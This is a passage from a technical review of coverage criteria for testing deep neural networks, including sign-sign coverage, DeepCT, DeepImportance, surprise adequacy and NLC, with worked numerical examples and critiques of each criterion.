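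The requirement on $u_2$ is meant to let a tester attribute the change in $v$ to $u_1$. Here that attribution is correct, because the output of $u_1$ after the ReLU falls by 2 while that of $u_2$ rises by 0.5. But the criterion fixes only the sign of $u_2$, not its size. The inputs (3.1, 3) and (0.9, 1) also cover $(u_1,v)$, since $u_1$ goes from 0.1 to −0.1 and $v$ from 1.1 to −1. Yet $u_2$ drops from 3 to 1, which accounts for 2 of the 2.1 by which $v$ falls. Ordinary MC/DC doesn't have this problem, because a condition that stays true has not changed.

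A neuron's value can also change a lot without changing sign, so Sun and colleagues added three criteria that use a value function. This is a rule, chosen by the tester, for when a change in value is large enough to matter, such as a minimum difference or ratio between the two values. In the table, the first input is always (3, 1), and the second input covers $(u_1,v)$ under the criterion named. All four criteria require the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer to keep their signs.

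| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Second input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value-sign | Changes value only | Changes sign | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Changes value only | (1, 5) | −4 | 5 | 3 |
| Value-value | Changes value only | Changes value only | (9, 1) | 8 | 1 | 7 |

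Sun and colleagues included changes in the decision neuron's value because a tiny change to an image can change its label, and the label depends directly on the values in the last hidden layer. In their experiments, the decision neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They describe these settings as experimental. They also left the value function for the condition neuron unspecified, partly to save time. Without it, two images that cover $(u_1,v)$ under value-value coverage automatically cover $(u_2,v)$, so the obligation no longer depends on which condition neuron is chosen.

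### Pairs in convolutional networks

For a position in a convolutional feature map, the conditions are the positions under its filter in the previous layer. A three-by-three filter over 512 maps gives 4,608 conditions. Sign-sign coverage, however, constrains the signs of all positions in the previous layer. The last three convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 100,352 positions each. To cover a pair of single positions in two consecutive layers of these three, a tester needs two images between which one position in the earlier layer changes sign and the other 100,351 do not.

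Two ordinary photographs will practically never be similar enough to count towards sign-sign coverage. Even in LeNet-5, the overlaps measured by Pei and colleagues imply that two images of the same digit differ in about 20 active neurons. A large and varied set of photographs could therefore score close to zero. This makes sign-sign coverage a poor way to judge an existing test set, but it can still guide a program that solves for a slightly altered copy of a seed image. The errors such a program finds will mostly be adversarial examples.

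Sun and colleagues also let the condition and the decision each be a set of neurons in one layer, which they call a feature. A feature changes sign only if all its neurons do, so a complete 14-by-14 map would need all 196 positions to change sign together. For VGG-16, they instead used arbitrary sets of neurons as conditions, each limited to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the layer, depending on the run. An arbitrary set need not correspond to a recognizable part of an object, such as a wheel or an ear, so covering such a pair shows only that some small group of neurons changed along with the decision.

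Skip connections also cause difficulty, because the pairs always come from adjacent layers. In a ResNet, the input that a block adds back can change the sign of a neuron after the addition while every neuron in the adjacent layer keeps its sign. Value-sign coverage could then attribute this change to the adjacent layer when it came from the skip connection.

### What it means for one criterion to be weaker than another

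Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if every test suite that falls short of 100% on the first also falls short on the second. In other words, a suite that fully satisfies the stronger criterion is certain to satisfy the weaker one. They give this ordering:

$$\text{neuron coverage}\;\preceq\;\text{sign-sign coverage}\;\preceq\;\text{coverage of every activation pattern}$$

Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage because both neurons in a covered pair change sign between two images, so each is active for one of them. An activation pattern is the list of signs of all the hidden neurons for one input. If two images can cover a pair, a suite with a test for every pattern includes two tests with the same signs as those images, so it covers the pair too. But some pairs may be impossible to cover, which would keep sign-sign coverage below 100% even if the suite included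 every pattern. Covering every pattern therefore guarantees full sign-sign coverage only if the tester first removes the impossible pairs. The short proof by Sun and colleagues omits this condition.

In the three-neuron example, the single input (3, 1) activates every neuron and completes neuron coverage. Sign-sign coverage of $(u_1,v)$ and $(u_2,v)$ takes three inputs: (3, 1), (1, 1.5) and (0, −1). Covering every activation pattern takes seven, because all combinations of signs are possible except a positive $v$ with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ negative. A deep network has too many patterns to cover them all. Sun and colleagues compare an activation pattern to an execution path through a program, and give an example with more than $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns.

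None of this means that a suite satisfying a stronger criterion finds more faults. Suppose the three-neuron network goes wrong whenever $v$ exceeds 5. These seven inputs cover every pattern:

| Input | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 5) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) | (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

All seven miss the fault. The input (9, 1) gives $v=7$ and exposes it, although on its own this input satisfies only the weakest of the three criteria. The ordering of the criteria guarantees that obligations are met, but meeting an obligation helps only if every test that meets it exposes the fault.

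*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) raises a similar objection to structural coverage in general. Coverage testing works best when inputs that meet the same obligation behave alike, so one can represent the rest. According to the paper, adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which the criteria divide the input space. If so, a correct result on one test is weak evidence that the network handles other inputs in that region correctly, and covering more regions won't necessarily find more errors. The argument is weaker for faults such as a mislabelled class, which can affect many similar inputs in the same way.

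The guarantee also applies only to complete coverage. If one suite scores 60% on sign-sign coverage and another 70%, the second doesn't necessarily have higher neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues also prove that multisection, boundary and top-k coverage are weaker than some of their value-based criteria, but only for a suitably chosen value function. Their experiments required a value to double or grow fivefold, which doesn't ensure that a neuron's values reach every section of its range.

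### Combinations within a layer

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCT, which applies a method for testing programs with many settings. Trying every combination of settings is impossible, but most faults involve only a few settings at once. Engineers therefore choose tests that together cover every possible combination of values for each group of $t$ settings. DeepCT treats the neurons in a layer as the settings, each either active (above 0) or inactive. It was meant to test interactions between neurons, which neuron coverage ignores, without enumerating all the states of a layer.

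A group of $t$ neurons has $2^t$ on-off configurations. *t-way sparse coverage* is the share of groups for which the tests have produced every configuration. *t-way dense coverage* is the share of all configurations, over all groups, that the tests have produced. If $\Theta$ is the set of groups and $s_\theta(T)$ the number of configurations of group $\theta$ that suite $T$ produces,

$$\mathrm{Sparse}_t(T)=\frac{|\{\theta\in\Theta : s_\theta(T)=2^t\}|}{|\Theta|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Dense}_t(T)=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}s_\theta(T)}{2^t\,|\Theta|}$$

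Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with four neurons and four tests.

| Test | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four possible configurations. Neurons $n_1$ and $n_3$ are always in the same state, so that pair shows only two configurations, and the same is true of $n_2$ and $n_4$. The other four pairs show all four configurations. Sparse coverage is therefore 4 of 6 pairs, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20 of 24 configurations, or 83%. *(p, t)-completeness* is the share of groups of $t$ neurons for which the tests have produced at least a fraction $p$ of the configurations. Here it is 100% for $p=0.5$ and 67% for $p=1$.

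The example also shows why such scores are hard to interpret. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually set each option independently, so a missing combination means a missing test. This isn't possible with neurons, because they all respond to the same image. If $n_1$ and $n_3$ are filters that detect nearly the same edge, there may be no image that activates one without the other, in which case no test suite could cover the missing configurations.

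DeepCT needs only the activations, but the number of neuron groups grows quickly. A layer with 512 feature maps, each counted as one neuron, has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three. Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT only on fully connected MNIST networks with three and five hidden layers, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* notes that its effectiveness on large, complex networks remains to be seen. Ma and colleagues also extend the measure to several layers, but they still form groups within each layer, so the measure does not relate one layer to the next.

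Sekhon and Fleming tried to combine DeepCT's approach with that of Sun and colleagues. Their criterion uses triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires each pair within a triplet to take all four on-off configurations. Ten random inputs reached an average of 8.9% triplet coverage on the three LeNets. On LeNet-1, where two inputs had completed neuron coverage, 550 inputs reached only about 11.6% triplet coverage, because configurations with an inactive neuron rarely occur there. Triplet coverage barely rises, whereas neuron coverage is almost always full, and it isn't clear that testers learn more from the triplet score.

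### Activation paths

DeepPath (2019) follows neurons through several layers. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), it treats the network as a weighted directed graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A path is a sequence of connected neurons, one per layer. Guo and colleagues explain that each neuron on a path is either active or inactive, and that a test covers a state path if it produces exactly that sequence of states. This corresponds to path coverage of a program, where testers follow whole routes through the code instead of checking each statement separately.

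DeepPath includes three criteria for paths of a chosen length $l$. As their names suggest, activated path coverage concerns paths on which every neuron is active, output activated path coverage concerns paths on which the last neuron is active, and full state path coverage concerns every possible sequence of active and inactive states along a path. A path of three neurons has eight such sequences. There are about 134 million three-neuron paths through three consecutive layers of 512 feature maps, so full state path coverage would require tests to cover more than a billion sequences.

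These criteria need only activations and the layout of the connections. They record that neurons were active together, which doesn't establish that one influenced another. In the three-neuron example, the inputs (1.1, 1) and (3.1, 3) both make $u_1$ about 0.1, but $v$ is negative for the first and positive for the second. The second input covers the active path from $u_1$ to $v$, although $u_2$ supplies nearly all of the sum that activates $v$.

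### Contribution coverage

*DeepCon*, by Zhou, Dou and colleagues, takes into account the weights between neurons as well as their outputs. It defines one neuron's contribution to another as the first neuron's output multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A neuron with a high output and a small weight may matter less to the next layer than one with a lower output and a large weight, and criteria based only on outputs can't distinguish the two.

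Their example has three hidden neurons that feed the output for the predicted class.

| Hidden neuron | Output | Weight | Contribution | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage counts A and C as active but not B, although B contributes more than A. DeepCon rescales the contributions to each receiving neuron so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. It then applies the threshold, and so counts the connections from B and C.

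The procedure works backwards from the output neuron with the highest value. It finds the connections into that neuron whose rescaled contributions exceed the threshold, and marks the neurons at the other end as active. It then repeats the search for each of those neurons until it reaches the input. A neuron with a high output therefore counts only if above-threshold connections link it to the predicted class. Each connection is one obligation, and contribution coverage is the share of connections that at least one test activates. In the example network, a single input activates 6 of 15 connections, for a score of 40%.

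Zhou and colleagues also wanted a criterion that would be practical for large networks. Sign-sign coverage, an MC/DC-style criterion, requires a tester to fix the signs of all other neurons in the condition neuron's layer, which is very demanding when the layer is wide. Zhou and colleagues overstate this requirement when they object that MC/DC-style coverage freezes the outputs of all other neurons in the layers of both the condition and the decision. DeepCon holds nothing fixed, and extracting the contributions takes about as much computation as one additional prediction per image.

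Rescaling also has drawbacks. Like the layer rescaling that DeepGauge was meant to avoid, it makes the result depend on the other neurons and can make a small difference look large. A's contribution is two-thirds of C's, yet A gets a 0 and C a 1. Connections with negative weights are a bigger problem. A connection that strongly suppresses a neuron can decide an image's label, but its contribution is among the lowest, so it will hardly ever count as covered. Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge this when explaining why their test generator did badly at thresholds of 0.5 and above. Outputs are never negative after a ReLU, so a negative weight can hardly produce a large contribution.

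### Relevance propagation and important neurons

DeepImportance also traces a decision backwards, but it uses the trace to choose a few neurons worth testing. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*. They objected that neuron coverage and multisection coverage count a neuron whether or not it supports the decision, so these criteria may credit a neuron that raises the score of a wrong class. They also objected that multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into an arbitrary number of equal parts, which need not correspond to different behaviour.

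To find the important neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's predictions. It starts with the score of the chosen class before the softmax and distributes that score backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron receives relevance from the next layer in proportion to its contribution there. For a fully connected layer $i$, the relevance of neuron $j$ is

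$$R_{i,j}=\sum_k \frac{a_{i,j}\,w_{j,k}}{\sum_{h} a_{i,h}\,w_{h,k}+\epsilon}\;R_{i+1,k}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{j,k}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Convolutional networks need additional rules for layers such as pooling and normalisation.

In the DeepCon example, the score of the predicted class is 0.76, and neurons A, B and C receive 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30 of it. Suppose two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 1 to neuron B. They receive three-quarters and one-quarter of B's relevance, or 0.195 and 0.065, and add these to what they receive from A and C. The total at every layer remains 0.76. Because of this conservation property, relevance accounts for the whole score, but individual values can still be misleading. If the contributions to a neuron are 5 and −4, the formula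 turns a relevance of 1 into 5 and −4, which sum to 1 but are both much larger than 1 in magnitude.

Gerasimou and colleagues add up each neuron's relevance over all training images and keep the $m$ neurons with the highest totals in a chosen layer. In most of their experiments, $m$ was between 6 and 12, and the layer was the last one before the output.

The next step replaces equal sections with clusters. For each important neuron, the k-means algorithm groups the activations from the training set so that values within a group lie close together. To choose the number of groups, the tool tries several and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. For one activation $t$, let $A(t)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $B(t)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette score is the average, over all the activations, of

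$$\frac{B(t)-A(t)}{\max(A(t),\,B(t))}$$

The score approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. If a neuron's outputs are mostly near 0 or near 8, two groups will score well, and there is no need to test 1,000 sections between them.

The test obligations are all the combinations of groups, one group from each important neuron. Each image belongs to the combination whose group centres are closest to its activations, and *importance-driven coverage* is the share of combinations that the suite reaches. If important neuron $n$ has $c_n$ groups, the number of obligations is

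$$\prod_{n=1}^{m} c_n$$

Six neurons with two groups each give 64 combinations, and 12 neurons with three groups each give 531,441. Each image reaches only one combination, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 1.9% of the 531,441. Gerasimou and colleagues calculate that using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two groups each, would give about $1.9\times10^{25}$ combinations. A small $m$ keeps the score usable but leaves out most of the layer's neurons.

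One test of whether the chosen neurons matter was to change the pixels most relevant to each decision and measure how far the neurons' activations moved. On LeNet-5, the important neurons moved by 4.18 on average, and the same number of randomly chosen neurons moved by 0.93. On the CIFAR-10 network, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, the distances were 112 and 47. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same relevance method selected both the pixels and the neurons, which makes some agreement likely. Neurons with large activations also tend to receive more relevance and to move further in absolute terms. Switching off the chosen neurons and counting how many predicted labels change would be a more direct test.

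Adding up relevance over the training set may also favour neurons that matter for many classes or for the most common classes. With 12 important neurons for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, a rare category might have none of its own, and faults specific to that category would then be hard to detect from the score.

### Critical decision paths

*NPC* (2022) extends relevance propagation to whole paths, arguing that a criterion should reflect the network's decision logic and the relations between layers. For each image, the method identifies the critical neurons in every layer and links them into a critical decision path. It then groups similar paths from the training images into a more abstract path that represents the logic those images share. To build these paths, the tester needs the weights, the activations and labelled training data.

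Guo and colleagues describe two forms of Neuron Path Coverage (NPC). The structure-based form measures the share of distinct critical paths that a test suite exercises. It concerns which neurons lie on a path and corresponds to control flow, the order in which a program executes its statements. The activation-based form measures how thoroughly the suite explores the outputs of the neurons along each path. It concerns how large those outputs are and corresponds to data flow, the values that pass through a program. DeepPath lists sequences of states wherever neurons are connected, while NPC lists only the paths that mattered to decisions on the training data. NPC's list is therefore much shorter, but a wrong decision may follow a path that never occurred in training and so is not on the list.

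*NPC* also reports that suites whose outputs are biased towards some classes have lower coverage. This is expected, because a suite without cat images leaves the paths for cats unused. A tester could detect that gap more easily by counting the predicted labels. The criterion is more useful if it can distinguish between suites with the same mix of labels, for example by showing that all the cat images in one suite follow a single path when those in the training set followed three.

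Shi and colleagues built on these paths in 2025 with *Markov chain coverage*, which Guo and colleagues summarise. A Markov chain describes movement between states by the probability of each next step. Here the steps follow the critical decision paths from layer to layer, and a transition matrix records how often each step occurs. The method compares the matrix for the training data with that for the test data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For probabilities $p$ from the tests and $q$ from training, the divergence in one direction is

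$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is 0 if the training and test probabilities are equal. If 80% of training paths from one state take one branch and 20% take the other, while the test paths split evenly, the divergence is about 0.22. The method sorts the layers' divergences into buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one value.

Full coverage therefore requires paths that diverge from the training data by small, medium and large amounts. Unlike NPC, Markov chain coverage can increase when tests use familiar paths in unfamiliar proportions. But the score doesn't show which path needs another test, and it depends on how the tester forms the test matrix. If one matrix summarised the whole suite, adding ordinary images could move an unusual divergence back towards zero and empty its bucket, so the score would no longer be monotonic. Calculating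 the divergence separately for each image would avoid this.

### Causal relations between neurons

Two neurons can be active together because one drives the other or because both respond to something else in the picture. If every car in a test suite stands on a road, the activations of neurons for "wheel" and "asphalt" will rise together, and those activations alone won't show which neuron leads the network to classify the image as a car. Testing a photograph of a car on grass would help to separate their effects.

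*Causality-aware coverage*, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns this into a test requirement. According to Guo and colleagues, the method records activations while the tests run and uses them to infer a causal graph, in which an edge means one neuron's activation affects another's. It then compares this graph with a reference graph and checks which edges the tests can falsify. The network's layout doesn't show how much influence passes through a connection, and the method is meant to fix this. It needs activations and a reliable reference graph but no class labels, so it also applies to a network that outputs a steering angle.

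Unlike sign-sign coverage, this approach doesn't require two images that differ in the sign of a single neuron, so it can use ordinary, varied images. But its score depends on statistical inference. Adding tests would fix a missing edge if the suite lacks the right images, but not if the inference method failed to detect a relation the images did exercise.

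## Criteria based on the distribution of activations

The list of activations that an image produces in a chosen layer is called its activation trace. The trace can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a test suite becomes a set of points. Surprise adequacy measures how far each point lies from those of the training images, and Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how widely the whole set is spread.

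### Three ways to measure surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that criteria based on counting neurons reveal little about any single image. Every image that keeps all neurons within their training ranges scores $1/k$ on multisection coverage, however ordinary or odd it is. They proposed scoring each image by its surprise, the difference between its activation trace and those of the training images. They assumed that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and concluded that a good test suite should include many degrees of surprise. Surprise is useful only up to a point, because a traffic sign would score very high for a network that classifies animals, but testers would learn little from the result.

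For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare an image only with the training images that received the same label from the network. The activations for a hairless cat, for example, may be common in the training set as a whole but rare among images labelled "cat".

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. It places a bell curve on each training trace, averages the curves, and takes the negative logarithm, so that a low density gives a high surprise. If $R$ is the set of training images, $a(x)$ the activation trace of image $x$, and $K_H$ a bell curve whose width depends on the matrix $H$, then

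$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}K_H\big(a(x)-a(r)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\hat f(x)$$

Suppose the layer has one neuron, the training activations are 0, 1 and 2, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A new image with an activation of 1 has a surprise of 1.2, and one with an activation of 6 has a surprise of 10.0.

This version has numerical problems when densities become too small for a computer to represent. Kim and colleagues could not compute it over all neurons at once, so they used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activations barely varied. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, in which Yuan, Pang and Wang introduced NLC, reports that some adversarial examples had infinite surprise. This seems to be why one set of adversarial examples did not raise the coverage score on any of three networks.

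The distance-based version compares two distances. Let $x_a$ be the training image with the same label whose trace is nearest to that of $x$, and let $x_b$ be the training image with any other label whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$. Then

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the network labels three new images "cat". For all three, the nearest training image labelled "cat" has the trace (2, 6). The training image closest to that one with a different label is a dog with the trace (8, 6), so the denominator is 6.

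| New image | Trace | Distance to the cat | Distance to the dog | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | (7, 6) | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (2, 11) | 5 | 7.8 | 0.83 |

Kim and colleagues intended high values to identify images near the boundary between two classes. Image 2 is near the boundary, but image 3 has the same surprise and is far from both classes. The result also depends heavily on individual training images. If another training image labelled "dog" had the trace (2, 5), the denominator would drop from 6 to 1 and all three values would be six times as large. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that an unusual image can also have low surprise because it lies close to noise in the training data.

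The third version comes from an industrial study of autonomous driving, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{(a(x)-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(a(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training trace and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training traces. The diagonal of $C$ contains each neuron's variance, and the other entries are covariances, which are positive for two neurons that tend to rise together and negative for two that tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3. An image that raises both neurons 2 above their averages is at a distance of 1.07 from $\mu$, while one that raises the first by 2 and lowers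 the second by 2 is at a distance of 2.83. Both images are the same Euclidean distance from $\mu$, but the second is farther by this measure because the two neurons usually rise and fall together.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, print this formula with $C$ instead of $C^{-1}$, evidently by mistake, since they later discuss the computation needed to invert the matrix. They also expect traces from complex networks to contain far more neurons than there are training images, in which case the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. They avoided this problem on the four smaller image datasets by using layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

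### How reliable surprise is

To test whether surprise is related to errors, Kim and colleagues sorted test images by surprise and measured accuracy on progressively larger groups. Accuracy fell as they added images with higher surprise, both on small networks for digits and on InceptionV3, an ImageNet network with 93 activation layers. Surprise is therefore related to errors on individual images, even in a deep network.

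The result depends on which version a tester chooses. The likelihood and distance versions ranked images similarly on a dataset of photographed house numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but their rankings were almost unrelated on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was 0.10. Kim and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis version for general use because it requires the least computation.

The choice of layer matters just as much. In 2018, Kim and colleagues used surprise to separate adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They measured the separation by the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. With the likelihood version of surprise and the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, an early layer scored 99.48% but the last hidden layer only 37.96%. A score below 50% means the adversarial examples tended to be less surprising than the ordinary images.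 The 2023 experiments covered 57 combinations of network, attack and version of surprise, and the deepest layer gave the best result in only 17, so testers can't default to the last hidden layer.

Even with the version and layer fixed, retraining the network can change the surprise scores. Weiss and colleagues found that the scores can be highly sensitive to randomness in training, such as the initial weights. An image could therefore score as surprising on one copy of a network but not on another with similar accuracy, and a tester might have to rebuild the test suite after each retraining.

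### Turning surprise into coverage

Surprise has no maximum, so a tester needs a further step to get a coverage score. Kim and colleagues choose a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ and divide the interval between them into $n$ buckets of equal width. If $s(x)$ is the surprise of image $x$, the surprise coverage of a test suite $T$ is

$$\mathrm{SC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,i : L+(i-1)w<s(x)\le L+iw \text{ for some } x\in T\,\}\right|}{n},\qquad w=\frac{U-L}{n}$$

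If the range from 0 to 2 is divided into four buckets, the three images in the cat example cover two of them. Images 2 and 3 fall in the same bucket, although one is close to the dog and the other is not.

Because the buckets form a finite list, surprise coverage has the three properties of a coverage criterion. Each image has a single surprise value and fills at most one bucket, so 100 images can cover at most 10% of 1,000 buckets. Surprise coverage has one list for the whole suite, whereas multisection coverage has one for every neuron. A suite could fill the surprise list even if the network labelled every image "cat". High surprise coverage therefore guarantees that the images range from familiar to unfamiliar, but not that they span different classes or are unfamiliar for different reasons.

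Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues set the bounds by hand for each network. For the likelihood version on CIFAR-10, they used a range of 0 to 100 in 2018 and −200 to 400 in 2023. They also changed the layer and trained a new network of similar accuracy, and coverage of the same 10,000 test images fell from 46.2% to 34.3%. A developer who saw only the two percentages might think the second test suite was worse.

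Kim and colleagues also measured how coverage changed as they added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. On MNIST, adding 1,000 images from each of five attacks raised likelihood-based surprise coverage from 34.1% to 71.0%, but neuron coverage only from 66.2% to 69.9%. On CIFAR-10, images from a single attack raised surprise coverage from 39.8% to 78.9%. They interpret these increases as sensitivity to diversity, but the attacks also push activations towards unusual values, which is what surprise measures. It's not clear that surprise coverage would rise as much with ordinary photographs of new subjects.

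A later variant, LidSA, keeps the buckets but calculates surprise differently. According to Kim and colleagues' 2026 review, it estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality of the traces, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby traces vary. It uses only the neurons that contribute most, the kind of selection also found in DeepImportance.

### How NLC measures the spread of a layer

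Yuan and colleagues argue that the layer, not the neuron, is the smallest meaningful unit of a network. They trained three models that shared a layer of two neurons, one to classify digits and two to generate them. The neurons' outputs formed clouds whose shape depended on the task. Criteria that measure each neuron's range separately can miss such differences, because clouds with different shapes can have the same ranges.

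From this argument and some practical considerations, they derived eight requirements for a coverage criterion.

| Requirement | How NLC addresses it |
|---|---|
| Describe continuous outputs precisely | Uses variances instead of thresholds |
| Reflect correlations between neurons | Includes the covariance of every pair in a layer |
| Analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed | Computes one covariance matrix per layer |
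| Respond to dense and sparse regions | Rises when outliers or new clusters widen the spread |
| Make use of the training data | Can start from the training covariances |
| Run as matrix operations | Uses operations that graphics processors speed up |
| Update cheaply as tests arrive | Updates the matrix without rereading earlier tests |
| Need no settings from the tester | Has no threshold, bucket width or choice of layer |

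NLC's designers judged that it meets all eight requirements and that none of the 12 earlier criteria does. This is expected, since they designed NLC to meet the list. The list is still useful because it shows which problems they wanted to solve. It does not require a criterion to have a maximum score or to be independent of the order of the tests.

For neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, with average activations $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_j$ over the test suite, the covariance is

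$$c_{ij}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\big)\big(a_j(x)-\bar a_j\big)$$

When $i=j$, this is the variance of the neuron. NLC takes the absolute value of every entry in a layer's matrix, averages them, and adds up the averages for all layers. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons,

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|c_{ij}^{(l)}\right|$$

To see how the score behaves, suppose the imagined neurons "nose" and "red" make up an entire layer. A test suite contains a blank wall, with activations (0, 0), and the clown, with (4, 4). Both variances and the covariance are 4, so the score is $16/4=4$. Now add an ordinary face, with (4, 0), and a red car, with (0, 4). The variances stay at 4 but the covariance drops to 0, so the score falls to $8/4=2$:

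$$\begin{bmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

The larger suite exercises each feature separately and both together, but scores half as much. Absolute covariances raise the score when neurons' activations vary together, so a test that exercises two features separately can lower it. The score can also fall because a variance falls, as in the earlier example, where adding activations of +5 and −5 reduced a variance from 100 to 62.5.

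Yuan and colleagues recognised that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises. In the example, they would ignore the face and the car if those images came after the wall and the clown.

They also defend the score's lack of a maximum. In their view, a score of 100% would give false reassurance, because the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring neuron coverage to 100% on ResNet while many combinations of outputs remain untested. They suggest that when the variance stops rising, it is a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. That could be a practical stopping rule, but the variance would also level off if a test generator kept producing the same kind of image.

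### Does NLC measure diversity?

Nobody knows the true diversity of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues compared suites whose ranking by diversity they considered obvious. They added random noise to copies of 100 test images to make one set as large as the original test set and another ten times as large. They argued that the original test set should score highest, because it contains thousands of different photographs, followed by the larger noisy set and then the smaller one. The table shows how much each set increased ResNet-50's coverage beyond what the training images had reached.

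| Score | Original test set | Larger noisy set | Smaller noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| NLC, ImageNet | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| 100-section coverage, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| 100-section coverage, ImageNet | 2.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

NLC gave the expected order on these and the other image classifiers, whereas multisection coverage increased more for noisy copies of 100 images than for the full test set. Yuan and colleagues conclude that most earlier criteria respond to the number of images rather than their diversity, and that surprise coverage mainly responds to how much images differ from the training data.

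But their figures show that NLC also depends on the number of images. On the three ImageNet networks, the larger noisy set scored eight to ten times as high as the smaller one, almost in proportion to its size. Adding more noisy copies of the same kind would hardly change the covariance matrix of a whole suite, so the higher score probably comes from the rule of updating only on increases, which lets small chance rises accumulate and discards the falls.

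A comparison on BigGAN, a network that generates images, gives better evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues compared 3,200 inputs spread over all classes with 16,000 inputs from half the classes. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, NLC was 654 for the smaller but more varied suite and 281 for the larger one, so in this case it gave more weight to variety than to the number of inputs. Most earlier criteria gave the larger suite a higher score.

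Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who helped devise surprise adequacy, wrote the 2026 critique of NLC with three other researchers. The two were therefore reviewing a competitor to their own criterion, though readers can check most of the critique's arguments directly. Kim and colleagues object that nobody can rank the noisy sets by diversity in advance, because the ranking depends on how one measures diversity. For example, two images that look nearly identical to a person can produce very different activations.

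To support this, they divided the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters according to their activations and chose one image from each. They made noisy copies of these 100 images and compared the distribution of the copies' activations with that of the full test set. The difference was about 140 times smaller than for a noisy set made from 100 images in one cluster. A set based on 100 images can therefore be fairly representative of the full CIFAR-10 test set. But the measure averages activations over images, which can hide missing combinations. The result also may not carry over to ImageNet, where 100 images can represent at most a tenth of the 1,000 categories, so the original ordering is easier to defend there.

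### Adversarial images and the mutant experiment

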